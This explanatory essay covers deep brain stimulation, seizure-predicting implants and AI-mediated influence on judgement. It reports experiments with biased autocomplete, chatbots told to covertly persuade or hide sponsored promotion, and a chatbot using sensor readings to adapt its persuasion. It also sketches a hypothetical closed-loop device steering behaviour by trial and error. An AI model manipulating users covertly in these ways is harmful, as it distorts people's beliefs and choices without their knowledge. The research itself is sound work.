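In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes far below the cortex and connect them to a device like a pacemaker. A clinician sets the strength, width and frequency of the pulses, and the patient can turn the system off. DBS relieves tremor, stiffness and slowness in many people with Parkinson's disease, which lets them do more of what they already wanted. Wilt, Merner and colleagues reviewed the research in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021) and found fairly consistent reports of progress towards patients' goals in work, leisure and relationships.

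Brain circuits for movement lie next to circuits that regulate emotion and restraint, so current meant for one can spread to the other. Case reports describe changes in mood and self-control, which clinicians can usually reverse quickly by adjusting the settings. Reversing them is harder when the same stimulation causes both the benefit and the harm, as it did for the manic patient in Richter's example.

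Medication makes it hard to identify the cause of such changes. Drugs that act on dopamine, a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, can lead to gambling, overspending or hypersexuality. Successful DBS lets doctors reduce the dose, but the lower dose can leave patients apathetic. If a man loses interest in his hobbies after surgery, the cause could be the stimulation, the lower dose or the disease, which often causes apathy and depression.

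Researchers disagree about how often personality changes after DBS. Wilt and colleagues found little evidence that it alters broad traits such as extraversion, but they had only one randomised trial to draw on, and most studies were too small to detect any but the largest effects. By contrast, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* reports that 12 of 17 DBS patients thought they had become less extraverted, and 11 thought they had become less conscientious. Fourteen of their 17 close relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions.

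These figures are weak evidence about the effects of stimulation. The researchers asked people to compare the patient's personality with what it had been before treatment, typically four years earlier, and the disease had progressed in the meantime. They also questioned 15 patients who received medication through a pump and had no electrodes in their brains. Ten of them reported becoming less conscientious, about the same proportion as in the DBS group. Much of the reported change may therefore have come from the disease, other features of treatment, or inaccurate memory.

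Interviews before and after surgery avoid some of these problems. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises research by Thomson, who interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before DBS and again nine months later. They described personality changes, which were greatest when the disease had progressed. Some, though, said DBS had helped bring back the person the patient had been before the illness.

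In psychiatric treatment, a change in personality may be what the patient hoped for. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that DBS can let patients behave more as they want to by suppressing obsessive thoughts. A count of all personality changes would group a man who had escaped his compulsions with one who had started to gamble.

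### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Unlike conventional DBS, which is open-loop, an adaptive (closed-loop) stimulator adjusts its own current. In early 2025, regulators in Europe and the United States approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease. It tracks a brain rhythm associated with slowness and stiffness and varies the current within limits that a clinician sets.

BCIs for mental disorders are less advanced. As Chandra and colleagues wrote in August 2026, these devices remain exploratory, and researchers have paid little attention to what it feels like to act through one. Chandra and colleagues want clinicians to ask patients to renew their consent regularly, because the devices can affect patients' mood and sense of identity over time.

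Automatic adjustment should reduce unnecessary stimulation, but it could also make side effects harder to trace. A woman who becomes irritable the day after her doctor changes the setting can report that the change may be the cause. If the current changes many times a day, she would need a log to match her moods to the settings. Checking whether the device is working is also easier in Parkinson's disease, where an examiner can see a tremor, than in depression, where doctors depend heavily on what the patient tells them.

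### Six people with a seizure-predicting implant

The best-known interviews about an AI implant concern a device that did not stimulate the brain. In an Australian trial, 15 people with severe epilepsy received an implant that learned which patterns of brain activity tended to precede their seizures. It sent its predictions to a handheld unit, which warned them with lights and sounds so that they could take medication or get to a safe place. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), five in person and one by email.

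Four of the six patients said the device had given them more confidence. One felt more in control and able to "push on and do what I wanted to do", which included playing cricket. Another, Patient 6, said she could bake and shower safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. The device had seemed like an alien to her at first, but in time "it became me", and she felt she had found herself with it.

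Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before. Patient 3 became depressed. She had coped with epilepsy partly by pretending she didn't have it, and a device that was "always beeping and always red" made this impossible. Before the implant she had felt strange only during seizures. Now she felt strange all the time, and she felt that she had no control over what she was going to do.

Patient 3's device only gave her information, which may have been accurate. She felt less in control of her life even though nobody hid anything from her or altered her brain activity. Patient 6 felt that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possibly distorted view of her abilities. They use "self-estrangement" for both kinds of change, so the word doesn't always mean that a patient was unhappy.

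Six interviews can show the range of reactions but not how common each one is. Even if the six were a random sample, one distressed patient would be compatible with a true rate of distress anywhere from below 1 percent to above 60 percent. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that it may be permissible to exclude from such trials people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. Preparing these people better, or letting them choose when and how the device warns them, would be less restrictive.

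### Why patients' reports are needed but not enough

Researchers have to ask a patient whether she feels estranged from herself or has stopped caring about her work, because a stimulation log can't show either. Standard questionnaires may leave out what she cares about most. Wilt and colleagues describe a promising alternative in which patients name the goals and values that matter to them, then rate them over the course of treatment. This would also create a record from before the device could have influenced the answers.

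A patient may still be wrong about how she has changed. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues assessed 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives reported that the patients acted with less forethought, but *Becoming more oneself?* notes that the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect.

It's unclear whether the relatives were right. A person who thinks less before acting may also reflect less on whether she has become impulsive. But Parkinson's disease often makes people unusually cautious, so a husband used to his wife's hesitancy might mistake her recovered spontaneity for recklessness.

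Even if everyone agreed that a patient had changed, her report would not be enough to establish whether the new value was her own. Like the brainwashed Beth, she might sincerely endorse the value, but by standards that the stimulation had also changed.

Because deep brain stimulation is reversible, clinicians can ask a patient the same questions with the current on and off, if it is safe to turn it off. If she endorses a value in both states, that is good evidence that the current isn't simply producing her approval. If her answers differ, the comparison can't determine which should count. A woman with depression might say without stimulation that nothing is worth doing, and it would be perverse to treat that as her authentic view just because the device was off. Her statements from before the illness and her reasons for each answer would help, but they might not settle which answer should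 count.

### Is stimulation too crude to control a mind?

The neural engineer Takashi Kozai thinks that people who fear mind control misunderstand the technology. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, Kozai (2026) compares the brain to a building in which one office sends a request to another and gets an answer that makes sense in context. He writes that stimulation is like putting a charge on the wires that run to every office. The lights flicker and the speakers crackle, so everyone knows there was a message, but nobody knows what it means.

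Kozai's evidence comes from touch and vision. One electrode in the brain's hand area may produce buzzing, the next tapping and another a cooling sensation, and researchers can find out which only by asking the person. Electrodes in the visual area produce phosphenes, or perceived spots of light, that don't combine to form a face. Getting a single electrode to produce one artificial sensation can take months. Kozai estimates that a seamless artificial world would require millions of electrodes, which would not fit in the skull without destroying or displacing most of the brain.

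To implant in a woman the belief that her sister had lied to her, a device would have to activate whatever in her brain represents her sister, the lie and the connection between them. That pattern is probably unique to her, and nobody knows how to find it, let alone produce it.

Changing someone's mood or how readily they act requires much less precision. Dopamine drugs reach far more of the brain than any electrode does and carry no information about gambling, yet some patients who take them begin to gamble. The drug makes rewards more tempting, and the idea of gambling comes from the patient's own memories and surroundings.

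A small shift can also matter when someone is nearly undecided. Ballesta and colleagues modelled choices with the formula $P=\Phi(X)$, where *X* measures how strongly the animal favours an option relative to the randomness in its choices, and Φ converts this into a probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, if stimulation added 0.2 to *X*, a person who would otherwise choose an option half the time would choose it 58 percent of the time. If she strongly disfavoured the option, with *X* at −2, the probability would rise only from 2.3 to 3.6 percent. The device could therefore change many minor decisions while rarely getting her to do something she firmly opposed.

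The crudeness of current methods still protects people, because it is easier to influence someone than to control the result. Dopamine drugs make some patients gamble and others overeat, but most patients do neither. Stimulating neighbouring sites in the monkeys' striatum could push their choices in opposite directions. Many effects also fade. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* describes a trial of 19 people in which ultrasound eased depression at 24 hours but was no better than a sham treatment at seven days.

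AI could weaken this protection by trial and error. Kozai says researchers must stimulate and then ask what the person felt. A closed-loop system could instead vary the current, measure what the person did next and keep the settings that raised its proxy objective, without anyone understanding why they worked. It would need many trials and a way to measure behaviour, and the person might well notice the bad settings. Nobody has demonstrated such steering in a person, but Kozai's argument doesn't rule it out.

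### Who sets the target

In ordinary clinical use, the patient asks for relief from a symptom, a clinician tunes the device for that purpose, and both can judge whether it has worked. The aim may be to change her mood. A stimulator tuned for someone else's benefit could use the same electrodes and even the same current. If a shopping company could secretly make a user more responsive to rewards while she browsed, it would be exploiting the effect that Yaakub and colleagues produced in the laboratory, and she would have no symptom by which to judge the result. No stimulator is known to work this way, and the side effects of DBS are not evidence that any does.

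Clinical tuning is transparent to patients only for the effects they know to expect. In Thomson's interviews, patients and caregivers seemed to have limited awareness that DBS could change personality. A couple who haven't been told about this risk may attribute new recklessness to the disease or the marriage, and never ask the clinic to adjust the settings.

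## How AI assistants without a neural interface affect judgement

Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI working through an implant changes its user's opinions. But hundreds of millions of people use ordinary AI assistants, so researchers can give thousands of them a biased assistant and compare their opinions with those of people who didn't have one. Some of this indirect evidence should apply to implant users, because a person who writes with a BCI cursor reads the same suggestions on the same kind of screen as everyone else.

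### Autocomplete with a slant

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested autocomplete on 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments, whose plans were recorded in advance. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the key question among unrelated ones.

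People who used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided, or about an eighth of the scale's full range. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

About 30 percent of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too, which suggests that people could be influenced without letting the AI write for them. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, or inferred their opinions from what they had written. The AI's arguments may also have come to mind more easily afterwards, which seems to best explain the shift among those who accepted nothing. Comparing this subgroup with the control group is less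 reliable than comparing the whole groups, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. However, opponents of testing were presumably the most likely to refuse them, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when one participant typed "In my view," the AI suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not.

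Roughly three quarters of the people who received the assistant's suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers measured opinions only in the short term, so the shift in their opinions may have faded within days.

### Why a warning may not help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

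Warnings sometimes make chatbots less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short notice explaining that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by about half. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, people who knew that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as people who did not know.

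These results make sense if a warning mainly helps people discount claims that they recognise as an opponent's. The AI in *Just the Facts* relied on evidence, which can convince people whatever the presenter's motives. Autocomplete offers its argument as the end of the writer's own sentence, and minutes later she may not remember which of her reasons came from the software. This explanation is untested. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the biased suggestion as someone reads it.

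Naaman's own precaution is to write down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the initial idea is his. An experiment with 104 Facebook users gives this habit some support, since people who did a reflective writing exercise were less likely to accept suggested security and privacy settings. Writing first is easy for a fast typist but much harder for someone who finds every word an effort, as many people with paralysis do.

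### Writing that becomes more alike

Suggestions can also change how people express themselves, whether or not they change opinions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks rooted in their own cultures. Some wrote alone, and others had suggestions from a model trained mostly on Western ways of writing. Indian participants who had suggestions adopted more Western styles, which affected both how they wrote and what they wrote about. The suggestions saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants.

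In this experiment, the people whose style the model already matched got more help from it and stood to lose less of their own style. This suggests that a shared assistant's influence is less random and less fair than in the urn model, where chance determines which habits all users end up with. A speech implant that relied on the same kind of model could produce the same pattern, and a user from an under-represented culture might have no other way to speak.

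Poddar and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves online with an assistant that favoured one topic, such as work or personal interests. Their results suggest that the favoured topic can influence which facts people mention about themselves. Strangers would have got a different impression of these people, who had not necessarily come to care more about their jobs.

Both experiments were small, and they don't show whether the changes last once the suggestions stop. People also change their style on purpose, for example when writing to a bank rather than a friend. The loss of autonomy is clearest when a writer would have preferred her own version but accepts the suggested one because it is quicker.

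### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments can show what a biased assistant can do, but not how often ordinary assistants undermine people's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

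The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. A conversation has the potential for reality distortion if, for instance, the chatbot confirms a user's suspicion that his colleagues are stalking him. Value judgement distortion becomes possible when users let the AI decide what is right or whether they are good people. Action distortion becomes possible when they let it make decisions or write messages that should express their own values. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, received complete scripts with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and seemed to send them word for word.

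Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. These averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations, and fewer than 1 percent of those had even moderate potential for any of the three harms, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Someone who talked to her family through an AI would have far more conversations about relationships than the average Claude user.

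The rates are also approximate. More than 95 percent of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for harm from actual harm, comparing the potential to a doctor's power over a patient's treatment, which the doctor may use well. They therefore also looked for evidence that distortion had occurred, such as users expressing regret or acting on false beliefs. They found evidence of reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 percent. Some users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

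The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Someone whose values had changed might, like the brainwashed Beth, have no regrets to express, and people who do regret something may not go back to tell the chatbot. The comment "it wasn't me" is slightly encouraging, because whoever wrote it still had her own standard for judging the message.

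Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This matters under the theory of preference shift because a company that trained on approval would reinforce such conversations. Many people may like to defer and would still like it after careful thought, but people can also rate a conversation before they know its consequences. For example, someone might rate a drafted message before she finds out how her sister reacts to it. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

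### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

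Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people have to sit through an argument probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a real chatbot can't force anyone to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI's impressive results in experiments have not visibly carried over to the real world.

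The autocomplete experiments found a much larger effect than the covert chatbot experiment, but their conditions also made influence much easier. Every participant had to write about the chosen topic, saw suggestions while working out what to say, and answered the survey soon afterwards. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot could influence users only when its topic came up, and probably few people discussed one economic policy with it very often. It also disagreed with its users, whereas autocomplete continued sentences they had already begun.

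A chatbot that hides its attempt to persuade may be less persuasive than an open one, partly because it must argue less to stay hidden. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for one side shifted people's views, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives some idea of how much less persuasive a chatbot is when it hides that it is promoting something. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people picked one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. When it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent did, so concealment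 removed about half of the chatbot's gain over the search engine. Only 14.6 percent of that last group reported noticing any bias.

Disclosing the sponsorship did not protect people much either. With "Sponsored" labels and a warning in advance, 55.5 percent still picked a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points after they were told about the sponsorship.

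Persuasion also fades over time, which could explain more of the gap between covert and open persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If concealment halves an effect of 0.36 and 40 percent of the rest survives, about 0.07 is left, still twice what Velez and colleagues found. This calculation is rough because it combines findings about books and politics and treats eight weeks of chat as one conversation. But it suggests that something else also weakened the covert chatbot's effect. Most likely, its topic seldom came up, or people have firmer views on economic policy than on books they have never read.

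The experiments are therefore compatible. AI seems to influence people most when they get its suggestion just before making a choice and don't yet have a strong preference. A person choosing a reply through an implant could be in this position dozens of times a day.

### What a neural interface would add

An AI that works through a neural interface might also affect judgement by being constantly present. Participants in the eight-week experiment could close the chatbot and talk to their friends without it, whereas Casey Harrell came to use his speech implant for an average of 9.5 hours a day, much of it to talk to other people. Constant presence would matter most for subjects that come up every day, such as how the user is feeling or whether her carers treat her well, because speaking through an implant won't make her discuss economic policy any more often than before.

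Small shifts would also matter more if they added up. If the covert chatbot's effect had kept growing at the same rate, it would have taken about 85 weeks to equal the effect of one open conversation, which is less time than Harrell has had his implant. But there is no good reason to assume steady growth, since each shift might fade before the next, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

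*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it could produce a large amount of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A recording implant would not help an AI deliver more arguments, because its user would still read and listen at the same pace. It could, however, let the AI respond to an error signal by replacing a suggestion before the user had decided about it. Whether this would make the suggestions more persuasive is unknown.

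The implant might also pick up signals its user did not choose to send. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this, though with heart rate and pupil size instead of brain activity. In the study, 24 people in virtual reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the researchers gave the chatbot readings from the headset's sensors and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned this halfway through the session. Before then, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without them. Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them.

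These are large differences for such a small experiment, but the readings may not have caused them. The chatbot also had extra instructions in those conversations, and it asked fewer questions and made more flat statements. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the instructions but give the chatbot another person's heartbeat. If it persuaded people just as well, the readings would not explain the differences.

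After participants learned about the sensors, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as far as before. They always learned this halfway through, so tiredness or practice could partly explain the lower ratings. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Brain signals could be more useful to a persuader than a heartbeat if they revealed a reaction to a particular word, or less useful if they were too noisy. Wei and colleagues did not test either possibility.

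Finally, a neural interface could give its user fewer chances to reject what the AI proposes. People already tend to argue less with chatbots than with other people. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

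People are probably less swayed by an AI's answer if they form their own first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer about two thirds of the time. Grok drafts replies for one Neuralink user, and someone who sees a draft like that before saying anything may have no answer of their own to keep.

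Rejecting a suggestion also takes time, and how much depends on the device. Replacing a 24-word suggestion with one's own words would take nearly four minutes at Harrell's old typing speed with a head-controlled mouse, and about 26 seconds at his average speed with the implant. A fast decoder could therefore protect its user from an AI's drafts by making it easy to write without them.

The protection would weaken if the device sent the AI's version unless the user stopped it. None of these experiments compared suggestions that people had to accept with suggestions they had to reject, so we don't know by how much. Even an easy way to refuse would only partly protect users, because people who turned down every autocomplete suggestion still moved towards the AI's opinion.

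## Companies' aims, revenue and the competition for attention

The company that makes an implant decides whether the device sends an AI's draft by default, leaving the user to stop it. It also decides which firm's AI writes the draft and what that AI learns from the user's reactions. These decisions will depend partly on who pays the company and for what.

### Who supplies the assistant

Elon Musk's companies make both the Neuralink implant and the chatbot Grok, and Neuralink has begun to connect the two more closely. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a prototype used by a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak. He silently says "Hey Neuralink" and states a task, and Grok then takes control of his computer and carries it out. Neuralink's engineers tested this during a 72-hour session at his home. They also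 replaced the button that had started and stopped the decoder with software that detects from his brain activity when he is trying to speak.

ALS eventually takes away the muscle control needed to press a button, so this software could preserve an ability that Neuralink's participant would otherwise lose. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that he also phoned his wife, with his synthetic speech sent directly into the call. But Neuralink has tested these functions with only one participant and has not published detailed figures on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliably it works with Grok.

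Bradford Smith could read each reply that Grok drafted before he posted it. An agent that operates a computer may take dozens of steps to complete one request, and checking them all would be much harder for the user. If Smith preferred another company's agent, he would need Neuralink to support it.

OpenAI is backing Merge Labs, a possible competitor to Neuralink. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs and sits on its board, although OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes his role as "in a personal capacity".

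OpenAI expects Merge's interfaces to benefit from "AI operating systems that can interpret intent", adapt to each person and work with limited, noisy signals. The decoder formula shows that, with such signals, the assistant might supply much of what its user appears to mean. Paradromics, a rival implant maker, questions in *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data* whether people want AI to be the main force behind their thoughts and behaviour. It has a commercial reason to raise the question, since it markets its implants as making richer recordings.

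Merge has no product yet. It plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue, and is thinking "in decades rather than years". In its announcement, OpenAI does not say who would pay for the assistant, or what it would do if the user's interests conflicted with the company's. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, Altman wants to think something and have ChatGPT answer.

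Companies that already sell to the general public could move faster. Meta paid about $1 billion in 2019 for CTRL-Labs, which developed a wristband for controlling computers, according to *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024). Meta is also exploring ways to build brain data into its smart glasses, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). Apple has filed a patent for earbuds with EEG sensors. Neither plan shows how the company would use the signals, but Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising.

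### The argument that merging protects human agency

The best evidence in the companies' favour is that implants have already restored abilities people had lost. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, used to operate a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Arbaugh felt he was a burden on his family. "I just draw in resources," he said, "and give nothing out." Now he moves a cursor by thinking. Private investment helped make this possible. Neuralink raised $650 million in a single round in 2025, far more than a university laboratory could normally spend on a device for so few people.

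Altman and Musk are also building these devices because they think people will need a closer link with AI to keep a place in a world where it surpasses them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes a 2017 post in which Altman guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Musk calls his goal a "symbiosis" of humans and AI, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*.

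Pugnet (2026) argues in *Phase Lock* that people's ability to steer AI is not keeping up with its growing capabilities, because they still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. He calls this the bandwidth problem. He thinks that constraining AI from outside can work for the next few years, but that only coupling human values and intentions directly to the machine will last. BCIs would carry more information between mind and machine, and would let AI learn what people want from their brain activity instead of inferring it from what they write. He warns that once AI is too powerful to steer, people will have lost the chance to set the terms.

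Bandwidth limits people who cannot speak or move, but it is less clear that it limits everyone else. Paradromics estimates that human thought and behaviour produce 10 to 50 bits a second. Ordinary speech already falls within that range, well above the rate of Casey Harrell's cursor. A faster way to approve an AI's plan for the economy won't help a minister who can't tell whether the plan is sound. Pugnet hopes that BCIs will eventually expand the mind's capacity as well, which would answer this objection, but no existing device comes close to doing so.

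Coupling a person and an AI can also change either of them. In electronics, a phase-locked circuit follows a reference signal, and Pugnet's proposal requires the AI to follow the human in the same way. A company that measured only how closely a person and her AI agreed could not tell whether the AI had learned her values or she had adopted its suggestions.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, who wrote *Artificial You* (2019), argues that if someone replaced more and more of their brain with AI components, the original person might at some point cease to exist. The resulting being might be someone else, and might not even be conscious. In that case, merging with AI would not have preserved the person's agency, however capable the new being was.

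Schneider's objection is much stronger against replacing parts of the brain than against reading signals from it. Arbaugh's implant replaces nothing, and Merge says it wants to avoid implants in brain tissue. Still, Altman and Pugnet need a link close enough to keep people relevant beside a far more capable AI. The more of a person's thinking the AI does to achieve this, the harder it is to say that it is the person who has kept up.

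### What companies do with brain recordings

Consumer headset makers have a longer track record than the companies that promise to merge people with AI. In a review for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, Genser and his co-authors read the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose devices anyone could buy online. They also sent the companies questions, but only 11 replied. The researchers concluded that 29 of the 30 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.

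Twenty of the 30 companies had policies that let them share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, most often with service providers. One ruled out sharing, and nine were unclear. Genser and colleagues count those nine as able to share, which produces their headline figure of 29. Two companies implied that they sold data, four said they did not, and 24 did not mention it. A company that doesn't mention selling data may be free to sell it, but the omission is not evidence that it has. Genser and colleagues reviewed what the companies wrote and make no claims about what the companies intended.

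A recent investigation by the journal *Science* found that Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, had trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of its users' EEG recordings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. The company says it first removed names and other identifying details. Its privacy policy had not explicitly mentioned this use, and Interaxon changed the policy after *Science* asked about it. Emotiv, another headset maker, also updated its policy after questions and now requires customers to opt in to such use.

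Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* reports that the investigation covered 57 companies. Four had no privacy policy, and another 11 had policies that applied only to website visitors. A customer who objects now may be too late, because it is very hard to remove one person's recordings from a model already trained on them.

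Companies that train models on sleep recordings have a reason to want customers to wear their devices for longer, whether or not the extra hours benefit the customers. The training itself does not manipulate the sleepers, and it may lead to useful products. The startup Piramidal trained a model on more than four million hours of EEG, and in a pilot study its system detected nine out of ten seizures. The Chinese company MATRIX is developing a platform that would pay people for access to their sleep data, which would at least make the exchange explicit.

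Sometimes the buyer is not the person who wears the device. Trucking and mining firms use SmartCap headbands to monitor workers' alertness, and a Chinese power company has reportedly sent employees home after sensors in their hats triggered a warning. Genser and colleagues describe a Chinese primary school that reportedly used 50 BrainCo headbands to monitor pupils' concentration. The data went to the company's server and the teacher, but not to the parents. BrainCo said the product was for training concentration, not monitoring it. A tired truck driver may well benefit from a warning, but the employer pays for the headband and can decide what counts as tired.

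### From a click to a brain signal

No company is known to sell advertising targeted using people's brain signals. Neuromarketing firms generally record volunteers' responses to test advertisements or products, rather than using a customer's own headset to choose what she sees. Levin (2023) writes that technology companies have pursued BCIs to analyse behaviour in finer detail, which shows an interest in such data but not a working advertising business.

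Companies funded by advertising have an incentive to collect brain signals. They earn more when people look for longer and respond more often, so their software uses past responses to predict new ones and ranks posts accordingly. Suppose a woman wearing smart glasses with EEG sensors sees 1,000 posts and clicks on ten. Her clicks reveal little about the other 990, though the company may also know how long she looked at each. A brain signal could provide a rough measure of her response to every post, before she had decided whether to click.

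Some of those readings would reflect interests that she did not want to act on, like the unwilling addict's craving. If she had resolved never to open gossip about her former husband, software that learned only from her clicks would eventually show her less of it, but software that learned from her brain activity could show her more. According to Undark (2023), EEG could also, in theory, reveal attention to things a user never meant to focus on, and algorithms might wrongly treat these reactions as important.

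*The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) argues that markets already reward companies for extracting data and maximising engagement, which makes it financially irrational to build AI that respects people's rights. Its evidence comes from social media and chatbots. Whether the argument applies to neural devices depends on how much brain signals would be worth to a company and what its rivals do.

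To see how competition might matter, imagine two firms that share an advertising budget of $1,000. If neither uses brain signals, each earns $500. If only one uses them, its advertising works better and it takes $600, leaving $400 for the other. If both use them, they split the budget equally again. Sensors and analysis cost $30. These invented numbers give the first firm the following profits:

| First firm's choice | Rival declines brain signals | Rival uses brain signals |
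|---|---|---|
| Declines | $500 | $400 |
| Uses | $570 | $470 |

Suppose two rival firms each choose whether to use neural signals, and each earns $70 more by using them, whatever the other does. If both use them, each earns $470, less than the $500 each would have earned if both had declined. Firms in this position would have a financial reason to want a rule that bound them all.

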